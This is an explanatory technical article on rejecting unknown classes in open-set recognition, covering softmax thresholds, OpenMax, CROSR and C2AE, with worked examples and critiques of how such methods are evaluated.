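# Rejecting Unknown Classes by Reconstruction and by Synthetic Examples

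## What is unknown-class rejection, and what could a generative model add?

Open-set recognition is the task of sorting inputs into a fixed set of known classes while rejecting any that belong to none of them. Known classes have labelled training examples, while unknown classes appear only at test time. Ordinary classifiers have no way to reject inputs because they are designed on the assumption that every future input will belong to a training class. This assumption often fails in practice. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) give the everyday example of a food classifier whose users upload selfies, and the more serious one of a self-driving car that encounters an object absent from its training data.

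Some remedies rely on generative models, which learn to produce or reconstruct inputs rather than only label them. CROSR and C2AE, for example, use how a network reconstructs or encodes an input to decide whether its class is unknown. G-OpenMax and its successors generate synthetic examples of unknown classes and train the classifier to reject them.

### Why a classifier calls a 7 a 1

Suppose that a developer trains a network on the handwritten digits 0 to 5 and then shows it a 7. The last layer of the network produces one score per class (a "logit" or "activation"), six in all. The softmax function turns these scores v into probabilities:

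P(j) = exp(vⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(vᵢ)

The six probabilities add up to one whatever the image shows, so a 7 must be divided among the digits 0 to 5. Suppose the scores for 0 to 5 are −1, 5, 3, 1, 1 and −1, because the 7 has a long stroke like a 1 and a bend like a 2. Softmax then gives "1" a probability of 85% and "2" about 12%. Subtracting 4 from every score makes the evidence for each class much weaker but leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the common factor cancels. Neal, Olson and colleagues (2018) use this invariance in their method in *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images*. It also explains why softmax can be confident about an unknown digit, since softmax compares the known classes with one another and discards how well any of them fits.

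The usual fix is to name the most probable class only if its probability exceeds a threshold δ, and otherwise to answer "unknown". In the example, a threshold of 0.9 rejects the 7, but a threshold of 0.8 lets it through as a 1. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed the highest softmax probability as a baseline score because it tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones. However, their digit classifier, trained on all ten digits, had an average confidence of 91% on random Gaussian noise. They attributed this to the fast growth of the exponential, which means a small increase in one score can change the output a great deal.

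Bendale and Boult raise a deeper objection in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2016). The threshold rejects uncertain predictions, but a classifier can be confident about an input from an unknown class. A scrawl halfway between a 3 and a 5 splits the probability between them and is rejected, although it belongs to a known class. If 7 is an unknown class, a crisp 7 that resembles a 1 far more than any other known digit is accepted. Mahdavi and Carvalho, in *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021), describe an extreme form of this problem in support vector machines, which separate classes with a boundary and grow more confident with distance from it. An input far from all the training data can therefore receive a known label with very strong confidence.

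### New class or new appearance

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) define the task formally in *Open-Set Recognition*. Training images are labelled with classes from a known set C, while test images come from both C and a set U of unseen classes. For each test image x, the model must return a probability distribution over C, assuming x belongs to a class in C, and a score for whether it does. Scheirer and colleagues' 2013 formalisation includes a penalty called open space risk, the proportion of the region labelled as a given class that lies far from the training data. A good open-set classifier keeps both this risk and its training error low. Bendale and Boult note that the definition does not specify how to measure "far" or in which space.

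Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the related task of deciding whether an input comes from a different source than the training data, whether or not its class is new. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) illustrates two relevant kinds of change with a classifier for cats and dogs. A dog in a raincoat against a dark background is covariate shift, because the image looks different but the right label is still "dog". A fox is semantic shift, because no training label fits it, even if it looks like a dog. For the digit classifier, a 3 in chalk on a brick wall would be covariate shift, and a 7 in familiar handwriting would be semantic shift.

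Researchers disagree about how far OOD detection and open-set recognition differ. Vaze and colleagues use OOD detection for every kind of shift, including shifts in low-level features such as texture, and open-set recognition only for semantic novelty. Yang and colleagues hold that most OOD detection already targets new classes, so the two fields work on one problem with different benchmarks, though OOD detection more readily allows extra training data and covers a wider range of tasks. The two are hard to separate partly because, as Yang and colleagues note, a change of classes ordinarily changes the inputs too. For a classifier trained only on other digits, a 7 is both a new class and a new arrangement of ink. A detector of unusual images will therefore catch some new classes, but its score alone will not show whether it responded to the new class or to the unusual input.

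### How researchers test rejection

In a class-split test, researchers hold out some classes of a single dataset. With MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, they train on six digits and use the other four as unknowns. They usually repeat this for five splits and average the results, since some splits are harder than others. The known and unknown digits have the same image size and come from the same scanner and pool of writers. In other datasets, classes can still differ in background as well as in the object shown. If ships are held out, for example, the blue water around them is also missing from the training set.

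An outlier-added test keeps all the classes for training and adds images from another dataset at test time. Yoshihashi, You and colleagues (2018) used both designs in *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition*, which introduced CROSR. For the outlier-added version, they trained on all ten MNIST digits and then mixed the 10,000 test digits with 10,000 outliers, which were characters from other alphabets (the Omniglot dataset), pure noise, or MNIST digits superimposed on noise. They chose this design because it exposes a classifier to more varied inputs than one dataset contains. But images from a distant dataset differ in appearance as well as in class, which makes them easier to detect, as *COOkeD* (2025) points out. The test also counts a 3 on a noisy background as "unknown" even though 3 is one of the training classes, so a method that correctly recognised the digit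 would be scored as wrong.

Papers on both designs commonly report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Hendrycks and Gimpel interpret it as the probability that a randomly drawn unknown example has a higher novelty score than a randomly drawn known one. Suppose three unknown digits have novelty scores of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, and four known digits have 0.1, 0.15, 0.3 and 0.4. The digits scoring 0.7 and 0.5 are each above all four knowns, and the one scoring 0.2 is above two. The unknown therefore has the higher score in ten of the twelve possible pairs, and AUROC is about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

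Neal and colleagues prefer AUROC because it requires no threshold. Nobody knows during training how common unknowns will be, and a measure that depends on a threshold reflects how well the model happens to be calibrated as well as how good it is. An operator still has to choose a threshold. In the example, a threshold of 0.35 rejects two of the three unknowns and one of the four knowns. At those rates, if only one input in a hundred is unknown, the classifier rejects about 37 known digits for every unknown it catches, while the AUROC is still 0.83. AUROC also doesn't measure whether the classifier names the known classes correctly, so papers report accuracy on those separately. Some, including the OpenMax and CROSR papers, use an F-score, which combines missed and false detections at a chosen threshold and is not comparable to an AUROC.

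### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult's OpenMax replaces softmax with a layer that can answer "unknown". It treats an image's list of class scores as a point in space. After ordinary training, the developer averages these points over each class's correctly classified training images to get the class's mean activation, then measures how far each of those images lies from that mean. The developer fits a Weibull distribution, which statisticians use for extreme values, to the largest distances in each class (the 20 largest in the paper's experiments). At test time, this distribution converts a new image's distance from a class mean into a probability that the image is an outlier for that class. OpenMax then lowers the scores of the few top-ranked classes and moves the amount removed into an added "unknown" score. It lowers a class's score more when the image is more likely to be an outlier for that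 class and when the class ranks higher. If the 7 from the earlier example lies far from both the typical 1 and the typical 2, OpenMax might lower the score for "1" from 5 to 2 and the score for "2" from 3 to 1.5. The unknown score is then 4.5, and a softmax over all seven scores gives "unknown" a probability of about 83%. The system rejects the image if "unknown" wins or if the winning probability falls below a threshold.

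OpenMax keeps the threshold because some unknowns land close to a class mean. Bendale and Boult expect this of a shark species missing from the training data, since its scores may closely resemble those of the known sharks. OpenMax also uses only the information in the class scores, which are trained to separate the known classes from each other and not to preserve anything else about the image. CROSR keeps the Weibull models and adds a code to the class scores, and the network must be able to rebuild the image from that code. G-OpenMax, introduced in *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification* (2017), also keeps the Weibull models and adds generated unknowns to the training set.

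### Models that rebuild and models that generate

An autoencoder consists of an encoder network, which compresses an input into a short list of numbers called the latent code, and a decoder network, which rebuilds the input from that code. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the reconstruction error, which is the distance between the input and its rebuilt version, measured in pixels or in learned features. The limit on how much information the code can hold is called the bottleneck. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so if the code also had 784 numbers, the autoencoder could copy every image, familiar or not. With only 32 numbers, it has to use regularities in its training images, such as ink forming strokes.

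A generative adversarial network (GAN) also has two parts, which improve by training against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator tries to tell those images from real ones. A plain GAN cannot turn a given image back into a code. To rebuild a particular image, one must either search for the random numbers that come closest to producing it or, as Neal and colleagues do, train an encoder alongside the generator.

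A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images step by step. It can generate a new image from pure noise or reconstruct a real image from a partly noised copy. In reconstruction, the amount of noise acts as a bottleneck, because the model has to use what it learned in training to fill in whatever the noise erased.

### The two hopes

Reconstruction methods assume that a model trained only on known classes will rebuild new images of those classes well and images of unknown classes badly, so that a large error signals an unknown. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, warn that neither assumption always holds. A copy of a known image that is perfect except for a one-pixel shift can still have a high pixel error. GAN-based methods assume that the generator has a latent code that yields a near-copy of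 any known image, but no such code for an unknown one.

Another hope is that generated examples can mark the edge of the known classes, since nobody can collect training images of everything that might turn up. Neal and colleagues generate images that lie just outside the known classes, label them all as one extra class, and train a classifier on the enlarged set. They compare the idea to a support vector machine, whose boundary depends only on the training points nearest to it. They also assume that known and unknown classes share one latent space. This seems plausible for digits, since a 7 consists of the same kind of strokes as a 4. But if moving through a latent space learned from the digits 0 to 5 never leads towards a 7, the generated examples may leave a gap where the 7 falls.

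Rejecting unknown classes by reconstruction error has its own weakness, because it treats being unlike the training images as the same thing as belonging to a new class. The error measures how far an image is from what the model can rebuild, regardless of its class. A 3 on a noisy background may be rebuilt badly although its class is known. If 7 is an unknown class, a model trained on 4s and 5s may still rebuild a neat 7 almost intact, since it is only a horizontal bar and a slanted stroke. Whether the error still tracks class is an empirical question, best tested with unknowns that share the style of the knowns. A high AUROC against photographs from another dataset would not settle it, since a detector of unfamiliar texture could get the same score.

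## How does CROSR use reconstruction to reject unknown classes?

OpenMax judges an image only by its class scores, which can lose details that don't help to separate the known classes. Yoshihashi and colleagues designed CROSR (Classification-Reconstruction learning for Open-Set Recognition) to fix this. They argue that class scores are good evidence of which known class an image belongs to, if it belongs to one, but contain too little information about the image to show whether it belongs to that class.

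CROSR trains one network to both classify images and reconstruct them. To reconstruct an image, the network has to keep details it could discard if it only had to classify the image. The network never sees unknown classes in training, so it cannot learn which details will distinguish them. CROSR therefore relies on the assumption that the details needed to reconstruct known images are also ones in which unknown images will differ.

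### The network

Yoshihashi and colleagues decided against putting a classifier on top of an autoencoder, the simplest way to combine classification and reconstruction, because an autoencoder narrows layer by layer while a strong classifier needs wide layers throughout. An earlier design, the LadderNet, keeps the wide layers and adds side connections that carry details straight to the decoder. Those connections do not compress anything, so a LadderNet has no short code for a detector to use. A short code helps because outliers are harder to spot in spaces with many dimensions, where most points are at a similar distance from the centre.

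CROSR's network, the deep hierarchical reconstruction net (DHRNet), keeps the wide path and puts a bottleneck in every side connection. The version for MNIST works as follows.

1. The main path classifies the image. Five convolutional layers, which scan for local patterns, each produce 100 feature maps, and two fully connected layers turn these into ten class scores y. If x_l stands for the features at stage l, each stage computes x_{l+1} = f_l(x_l).
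2. After each pooling layer, which shrinks the maps, a side branch compresses the features into a code with 32 channels: z_l = h_l(x_l).
3. The decoder runs back from the top of the network to the image. At each stage it expands z_l to full width again, adds the result to what it has rebuilt so far, and applies another convolution: x̃_l = g_l(x̃_{l+1} + h̃_l(z_l)). The last stage gives the rebuilt image x̃.

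Training minimises the sum of two losses, each with a weight of 1. The first is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which is small when the model gives the right class a high probability. The second is the reconstruction loss, the distance between x and x̃. Yoshihashi and colleagues note that the reconstruction weight should in principle be as large as the classification accuracy allows, but they were satisfied with the default and did not tune it.

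Adding reconstruction as a second task barely changed accuracy on the known classes. On MNIST, accuracy rose from 99.1% to 99.2%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it fell from 93.4% to 93.0% with a plain network and from 94.4% to 94.0% with DenseNet, a stronger one. *Class-Specific Semantic Reconstruction for Open Set Recognition* (2022) treats such small losses as inherent in joint training, because the network has to encode background that helps it rebuild the image but makes classification harder.

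### The score

At test time the network computes y and the codes z_l. For each code, the detector takes the strongest response across the image in each of the 32 channels, then joins the resulting vectors into a single vector z. The decoder used the full maps in training, but z records only that a feature was present, not where it was.

CROSR then measures how far the image lies from each known class:

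d(x, C_i) = ‖[y, z] − μ_i‖

Here [y, z] is the class scores and the code written one after the other, and μ_i is the average of that long vector over the training images of class i. OpenMax uses the same distance with y alone. The rest also follows OpenMax, with a Weibull distribution for each class that turns the distance into a degree of membership:

p(x ∈ C_i) = exp(−(d / η_i)^{m_i})

The scale η_i and the shape m_i come from the 20 most distant training images of the class. (For DenseNet on CIFAR-10, Yoshihashi and colleagues raised this to 50, because OpenMax did badly with 20.)

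Suppose a 7 has class scores at a distance of 1 from the average for "1", and a code at a distance of 4. Let the scale be 3 and the shape 2. Using the class scores alone, its membership in "1" is exp(−1/9), or 0.89, so the 7 is accepted as a 1. With the code included, the squared distance is 1 + 16 = 17 and membership falls to exp(−17/9), or 0.15. A real system would fit a different scale to the longer vector, since known digits vary in z too, but the code would still add to the distance. The code can help only if unknowns vary in it more than knowns do.

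### CROSR does not threshold reconstruction error

At test time, CROSR applies OpenMax to y and z together. It never computes reconstruction error at this stage, because its decoder runs only in training. Later papers nevertheless often describe CROSR as a method that rejects images it reconstructs badly. *Fully Convolutional Open Set Segmentation* (2020), for example, introduces C2AE as using the reconstruction error of the input "similarly to CROSR", and *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) lists CROSR's network beside C2AE among reconstruction-based detectors. The description fits C2AE (Oza and Patel, 2019), which sets a threshold on reconstruction error. Salehi and colleagues describe CROSR's test correctly, but say that training minimises the reconstruction error of every layer, when CROSR penalises only the error on the input image.

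CROSR doesn't run the decoder when it classifies an image, so it can reject a 7 that the decoder would have rebuilt well, if the 7's code is far from every class average. It can also accept an image that the decoder would have rebuilt badly, if the image's scores and code happen to lie near a class average. Leaving out the decoder keeps the method fast. The plain network took 16.5 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image with CROSR and 11.7 with OpenMax.

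There is some evidence that the latent code is a better signal than the reconstruction error. *Conditional Gaussian Distribution Learning for Open Set Recognition* (2020) introduced CGDL, a successor to CROSR that checks both. In its ablation on CIFAR-100, with 15 known classes, a detector that used only the error did worst, and adding the error to a detector based on the code helped a little.

### Digits, foreign characters and noise

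Yoshihashi and colleagues report most of their results as macro-averaged F1. For each class, F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of images correctly put in the class, FP the number wrongly put there, and FN the number of images of the class that were put elsewhere. The macro average is the unweighted mean of the F1 scores for the ten digits and "unknown".

With Omniglot characters as the outliers, CROSR scored 0.793, while OpenMax on an ordinarily trained network scored 0.680. With MNIST digits on a noisy background, CROSR scored 0.827 and OpenMax scored 0.720. CROSR did worse than OpenMax on pure noise, which Yoshihashi and colleagues call the easiest outliers, scoring 0.826 against 0.890.

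CROSR's average F1 of 0.826 on noise is weaker than it looks, because a classifier that never rejects anything could score the same. The test set has about 1,000 images of each digit and 10,000 of noise. If such a classifier called every noise image an 8, its F1 would be about 0.17 for 8 and 0 for "unknown", but the other nine digits would stay at about 0.99, so the average would still be 0.83. This doesn't prove that CROSR accepted all the noise, but plain softmax on the same backbone also scored 0.826. If the classifier instead spread the noise evenly over the ten digits, the average would be about 0.60, although it would be no worse at rejection. On Omniglot, softmax scored 0.592, close to that figure, so CROSR's 0.793 there does reflect rejection. Because the average depends on how accepted outliers are spread over the digits, F1 scores for different outlier sets cannot be compared.

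Later comparisons can hide the result on noise. The CGDL paper reports its own 0.859 on pure noise as the best score and lists OpenMax at 0.826, but that is OpenMax run on CROSR's network. Ordinary OpenMax scores 0.890, higher than both.

The code was probably not at fault. Yoshihashi and colleagues replaced the distance to the class average with a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the known examples without needing any unknowns. On the same network, the score on pure noise rose from 0.826 to 0.979, and on noisy digits from 0.827 to 0.976. The same method applied to the ordinary network's class scores reached only 0.899 and 0.919, so the code did help. But on Omniglot the change lowered the score from 0.793 to 0.702, and none of the detectors they tried was best on all three sets. Measuring distance from the average treats each class as a ball, which evidently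 suits some outliers and not others.

### Reconstruction training or latent code?

CROSR changes OpenMax in two ways. It trains the network to reconstruct its input, and it gives the code to the detector. Yoshihashi and colleagues also tested the OpenMax score on the reconstruction-trained network without the code, which separates the two effects. For CIFAR-10, they took outliers from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of objects, and LSUN, a collection of scenes. They cropped or resized these images to CIFAR-10's 32 by 32 pixels. The table gives the F1 scores.

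| Known classes and network | Outliers | OpenMax, ordinary training | OpenMax, reconstruction training | CROSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, plain | Omniglot | 0.680 | 0.780 | 0.793 |
| MNIST, plain | Digits on noise | 0.720 | 0.816 | 0.827 |
| MNIST, plain | Pure noise | 0.890 | 0.826 | 0.826 |
| CIFAR-10, plain | ImageNet, cropped | 0.660 | 0.655 | 0.721 |
| CIFAR-10, plain | ImageNet, resized | 0.684 | 0.675 | 0.735 |
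| CIFAR-10, plain | LSUN, cropped | 0.657 | 0.656 | 0.720 |
| CIFAR-10, plain | LSUN, resized | 0.668 | 0.664 | 0.749 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | ImageNet, cropped | 0.696 | 0.729 | 0.733 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | ImageNet, resized | 0.688 | 0.760 | 0.763 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | LSUN, cropped | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.714 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | LSUN, resized | 0.726 | 0.728 | 0.731 |

On MNIST, nearly all of the gain on Omniglot and noisy digits came from training the network to reconstruct, which improved its class scores for rejecting unknowns. Adding the code gained only about 0.01. On CIFAR-10 with the plain network, reconstruction training alone gave no gain, and adding the code gained between 0.06 and 0.09. Yoshihashi and colleagues concluded that the detector has to use the code explicitly on natural images.

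Their DenseNet results do not fit that conclusion well. With DenseNet, reconstruction training raised F1 by up to 0.07, and the code added only 0.002 to 0.004. The F1 tables don't show variation between runs, so the gain from the code could be chance. How much the code helps seems to depend on the network as much as on the kind of image, and the experiments don't explain why.

The evidence for the bottleneck is clearer. Yoshihashi and colleagues applied CROSR's score to a LadderNet, whose side connections are uncompressed, and got between 0.621 and 0.631 on the four CIFAR-10 tests. OpenMax on the same LadderNet scored between 0.652 and 0.670, and even plain softmax did better than CROSR's score. The extra information hurt detection unless the network compressed it.

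### Unknowns from the same dataset

All of these image tests add outliers from another dataset, so the unknowns differ from the knowns in more than their class. The CIFAR-10 outliers come from *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which made them by cutting random patches from larger photographs or shrinking the photographs. *CSI* (2020) found that the shrunken versions contain artificial noise from a faulty resizing operation. A score that measured only an image's smoothness, without a neural network, detected them surprisingly well but failed on a corrected version of the sets. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) found that existing detectors also made unusually few errors on LSUN images resized by copying the nearest pixel, the crudest method.

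CROSR's largest gain over OpenMax on the plain network, 0.081, was on resized LSUN. Resizing cannot explain all of CROSR's success, since the gains on the two cropped sets (0.061 and 0.063) were larger than the gain on resized ImageNet (0.051). But cropping also makes images differ from those in CIFAR-10, because a random patch of a large photograph will often show a piece of wall or grass, while a CIFAR-10 picture usually frames a whole object.

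The text experiment avoids this problem. DBpedia contains Wikipedia articles in 14 categories. Yoshihashi and colleagues trained on four categories and held out others as unknowns. They used a small convolutional network that had a code of 25 numbers and learned to rebuild the words of the article. With ten unknown categories, CROSR scored 0.582, OpenMax 0.532 and softmax 0.460. DOC, a document classifier that gives each class its own yes-or-no output, scored 0.507. With four unknown categories, CROSR scored 0.765 and OpenMax 0.729. With no unknowns, every method scored about 0.99. Known and unknown articles come from the same source in the same format, so CROSR's gain of 0.04 to 0.05 over OpenMax probably does reflect differences in subject, though a score of 0.582 still means many errors.

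The CGDL paper ran the released code on image datasets, using five random splits of the classes into six known and four unknown. On MNIST, CROSR scored 0.803 and OpenMax 0.798, a difference well within the spread between runs (0.013 and 0.018). CROSR had led by 0.11 when the unknowns were foreign characters instead of other digits from the same collection. On CIFAR-10, CROSR scored 0.668 and OpenMax 0.623, though OpenMax's score varied by 0.038.

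Cao, Luo and Klabjan (2020), in *Open-Set Recognition with Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*, found a possible reason when they re-ran CROSR as a baseline for their own model. They held out classes of CIFAR-10 and plotted the two parts of CROSR's vector separately. The code z did little to group the known classes, so the class scores y dominated the decision. This can happen because CROSR adds the squared distances in y and z without weighting them, and classification training pushes the values in y towards extremes. If a typical distance is 10 in y and 1 in z, including z changes the total distance by about half a percent.

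Yoshihashi and colleagues published their own plots, in which known and unknown images separate more clearly once z is included. Both findings can be true, because their unknowns were Omniglot characters and LSUN scenes, and z can separate images from other datasets without grouping the known ones by class. But if the average z is much the same for every class, the distance in z mostly measures how much an input differs from the typical training image. That would explain why CROSR gains so much on outliers from other datasets and so little on held-out digits.

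Cao and colleagues also doubt the Weibull step. On the same CROSR vectors, a plain threshold on the distance to the nearest class average did better than the Weibull fit in three of their four experiments. They suggest that a few training images far from their class average can badly distort the fit. They chose their thresholds using a validation set that included examples of the unknown classes, which a developer would not normally have.

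### The threshold of 0.5

Yoshihashi and colleagues computed every F1 score in these comparisons at a fixed threshold of 0.5, so the scores depend partly on calibration, and two detectors that rank the images identically can still differ in F1. For CIFAR-10 against cropped ImageNet with the plain network, they also plotted F1 over a range of thresholds, and CROSR led throughout. They published no such plot for the other outlier sets or for DenseNet, where the margins were much smaller.

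One advantage of a fixed threshold is that nobody can tune it on the test set. *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (2022) reports that researchers often choose thresholds on the test set and report only the highest F1. It also describes macro-F1 as counter-intuitive for open-set tests, and the noise result on MNIST is a good example. *Class-Specific Semantic Reconstruction for Open Set Recognition* kept CROSR's outlier-added tests and F1 but replaced the 0.5 threshold with one that accepts 95% of the known images, so each method gets a threshold suited to its own scores.

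AUROC needs no threshold, and Yoshihashi and colleagues used it to compare CROSR with GAN-based methods, finding differences within the error bars. But *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) strongly advises against AUROC for this task because it doesn't measure accuracy on the known classes. The open-set classification rate curve is an alternative that plots the share of known images both accepted and correctly classified against the share of unknown images accepted.

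An operator still cannot tell from a curve where to set the cut-off. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (2026) therefore also reports accuracy at one operating threshold, with known and unknown images weighted equally. *SmoothOperator* (2026) does not use that measure because choosing the threshold requires stand-in unknowns, which often come from another dataset. This objection is serious for a detector like CROSR, because a threshold that works for foreign characters may be much too lenient for an unknown 7 in familiar handwriting.

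## How does C2AE turn reconstruction error into a rejection rule?

C2AE (Class Conditioned Auto-Encoder) reconstructs every test image and rejects those whose reconstruction error exceeds a threshold calculated from the training images. CROSR, by contrast, does not run its decoder at test time, and Yoshihashi and colleagues fixed its threshold at 0.5. Calculating C2AE's threshold is the hard part, because a developer can measure reconstruction errors for the known classes but has no unknown images to compare them with.

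Oza and Patel avoid this problem by giving the decoder a class label along with the image's code. The decoder learns to rebuild the image when the label is right and to produce a different image when the label is wrong. A 3 with the label "1" can then stand in for an unknown such as a 7, which would not fit the label "1" either. At test time the system tries every known label on the new image and rejects the image if none of them gives a good reconstruction.

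### Training the encoder and decoder

Oza and Patel first train an encoder F and a classifier together in the usual way. The encoder turns an image x into a code z = F(x), and the classifier predicts a class from z. Before testing, they freeze both and train a decoder G to turn codes back into images.

The label enters between the encoder and the decoder. The label for class j is a vector l_j with one number for each known class, which is 1 for class j and −1 for the others. Two small layers, H_γ and H_β, turn this vector into two others of the same length as the code, γ_j = H_γ(l_j) and β_j = H_β(l_j). The decoder then receives

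z_j = γ_j ⊙ z + β_j

where ⊙ multiplies the vectors number by number. Suppose the code is (2, −1), and the label gives γ = (1.5, 0) and β = (0, 1). The decoder receives (3, 1), so the label has strengthened one feature and replaced the other with a constant.

Each training image goes through the decoder twice. With its own label, the decoder has to reproduce the image. With a wrong label, it has to produce some other training image x′ from a different class. The training minimises a weighted sum of the two errors:

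L = 0.9 · ‖x − G(z_match)‖₁ + 0.1 · ‖x′ − G(z_non-match)‖₁

The bars with the subscript 1 denote the sum of the absolute differences over all pixels, and the loss averages this sum over the training images. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, training mostly rewards good reconstruction of known images. In the non-match case, the decoder's input does not determine which image it should produce. Because the loss uses absolute differences, it is lowest when the decoder outputs the median of the possible target images at each pixel, which would usually look like a blur.

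Because C2AE freezes the encoder, training the decoder cannot affect accuracy on the known classes, whereas CROSR's joint training slightly lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018), a survey whose later version covers C2AE, tentatively attributes the method's success to separating classification from the detection of unknowns, since it is very hard to find a single score that does both. But the encoder keeps only what helped it classify. If a car's colour made no difference to its class, z may contain no information about the colour, and the decoder would have to rebuild a red car in some average colour.

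### Calculating the threshold

After training, Oza and Patel run the training images through the decoder with right and wrong labels and record the errors. The threshold τ should lie where the largest match errors overlap with the smallest non-match errors, so they model only those two tails. For each tail they fit a generalised Pareto distribution, which extreme value theory offers as an approximation for values beyond a high cut-off u:

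G(w) = 1 − (1 + ζ(w − u)/μ)^(−1/ζ)

G(w) is the share of the values above u that lie below w. The scale μ sets how far the tail stretches, and ζ sets how slowly it decays. C2AE chooses u using the mean excess, the average amount by which the values above u exceed it. When a tail follows a generalised Pareto distribution, the mean excess changes linearly with u. The distribution describes only large values, so C2AE negates the non-match errors to make the smallest the largest.

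They then choose the τ that minimises the expected share of mistakes:

P_error(τ) = (1 − p_u) · P(match error > τ) + p_u · P(non-match error < τ)

Here p_u is the assumed probability that a test image is unknown. Match errors above τ represent known images that C2AE would wrongly reject, and non-match errors below τ represent unknown images that it would wrongly accept.

Suppose that the large match errors start at 0.10 and become exponentially rarer as they rise, with a scale of 0.02. The small non-match errors start at 0.20 and become rarer at the same rate as they fall, and both tails hold the same share of their errors. If a developer expects a share p_u of inputs to be unknown, the best threshold is 0.15 + 0.01 · ln((1 − p_u)/p_u). This gives 0.15 when half of all inputs are expected to be unknown. When only 1% are, the threshold rises to 0.196, because at 0.15 the developer would be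 more likely to reject a known image than to accept an unknown one.

Suppose that the known classes are the digits 1, 2 and 3. An image of a 1 gives errors of 0.08, 0.21 and 0.25 under the three labels. The smallest is below 0.15, so C2AE accepts the image and gives it the class that the classifier predicts. A 7 gives errors of 0.19, 0.22 and 0.24. None is below 0.15, so C2AE rejects it. With the threshold of 0.196, C2AE accepts the same 7, even though only the developer's guess about how common unknowns are has changed.

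### Guessing how many inputs are unknown

In their main threshold experiment, Oza and Patel set p_u to half the "openness" of the test, a measure that Scheirer and colleagues introduced:

O = 1 − √(2·N_train / (N_test + N_target))

N_train is the number of classes in training, N_test is the number in the test, and N_target is the number the system has to recognise. Openness is 0 when the test has no unknown classes and approaches 1 as their number grows. Oza and Patel reason that unknown images become more likely as openness rises, so p_u should rise too.

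Openness can't be calculated for a deployed system, because nobody can count the classes it has yet to encounter. Even with the right count, openness would not determine p_u, the share of images that are unknown, because it depends only on the number of classes. In the usual split of MNIST into six known and four unknown digits, openness is 13.4%, which would give a p_u of 0.067, although about 40% of the test images are unknown.

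*Open Set Recognition with Conditional Probabilistic Generative Models* (2020) describes an autoencoder that gives each known class its own region of the latent space. It sets the error threshold so that 95% of the training images pass. This rule needs neither p_u nor non-match errors, but the developer can't tell from it how many unknowns will also pass. The model also rejects an image whose latent code is far from every known class. Reconstruction error alone was the worst detector, as in CGDL's ablation.

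C2AE's calculation has another weakness. Each non-match error comes from a single wrong label, but the test takes the smallest error over all the labels. An unknown image's smallest error will therefore tend to be lower than a typical non-match error. The difference should grow with the number of known classes, because each class adds another chance of a low error. In Oza and Patel's published histograms, however, the errors of unknown test images resembled the non-match errors from training, so the effect may be small when there are few classes.

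Trying every label also takes time, because C2AE runs the encoder once per image and the decoder once per known class. With a thousand known classes, it would need a thousand decoder passes per image. Oza and Patel acknowledge the longer test time as a drawback.

### Twelve known faces

Oza and Patel tested the complete rule, including its threshold, on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a collection of photographs of people. The known classes were the 12 people with more than 50 images each, and they trained on 80% of those images. They varied the number of unknown people from 18 to 5,705, adding them in order of how many images each had. This is close to a pure test of semantic novelty, since known and unknown faces come from the same collection.

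C2AE had the highest F-measure among the methods compared and stayed relatively stable as openness rose to 93%. DOC did better than two older statistical methods until openness passed 50%, then did worse. To make the comparison fair, Oza and Patel gave those two methods the features from C2AE's encoder.

The result is more surprising because p_u must have been far too low. The formula gives 0.47 at an openness of 93%, but unknowns must have made up nearly all of the test, since the 5,705 unknown people supplied at least one image each and the known test images were only a fifth of the pictures of 12 people. If the threshold still worked, the match and non-match errors probably overlapped little on these faces, since p_u matters only where they overlap.

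To see which parts of C2AE helped, Oza and Patel started from an ordinary classifier and added the parts in steps.

| Version | How it decides that an image is unknown | F-measure |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | Highest softmax probability is below 0.5 | Weakest |
| With a decoder trained only to rebuild the input | Error is above 95% of the largest training error | Drops quickly as openness rises |
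| With labels and the non-match loss | Threshold comes from the raw match and non-match errors | Relatively stable |
| With Pareto tails, p_u = 0.5 | Threshold minimises the expected mistakes | Higher again |
| Complete C2AE, p_u = half the openness | Same calculation | Slightly higher |

Oza and Patel credit the non-match loss with the stability that appears in the third version. But that version also introduces the labels and replaces the threshold, and F-measure is sensitive to the threshold. The previous version's rule is crude because its threshold is the largest training error, so one badly rebuilt training image can make it accept nearly everything. An AUROC for each version would have separated improvements in the score from improvements in the threshold, but Oza and Patel report only the F-measure here. In the last step, setting p_u from the openness gained little over a fixed 0.5,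 so a developer who cannot know the openness loses little by using the fixed value, at least on these face images.

### The CIFAR-10 result

Oza and Patel also measured AUROC, which tests the reconstruction errors without the threshold. They divided classes into known and unknown within each of four datasets: MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet (20 known classes and 180 unknown). Two more tests, CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50, use four CIFAR-10 classes as known and 10 or 50 CIFAR-100 classes as unknown.

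On digit images, C2AE barely improved on earlier methods, which were already close to the maximum score. It improved much more on objects, reaching an AUROC of 0.895 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.699 for the best earlier method, by Neal and colleagues.

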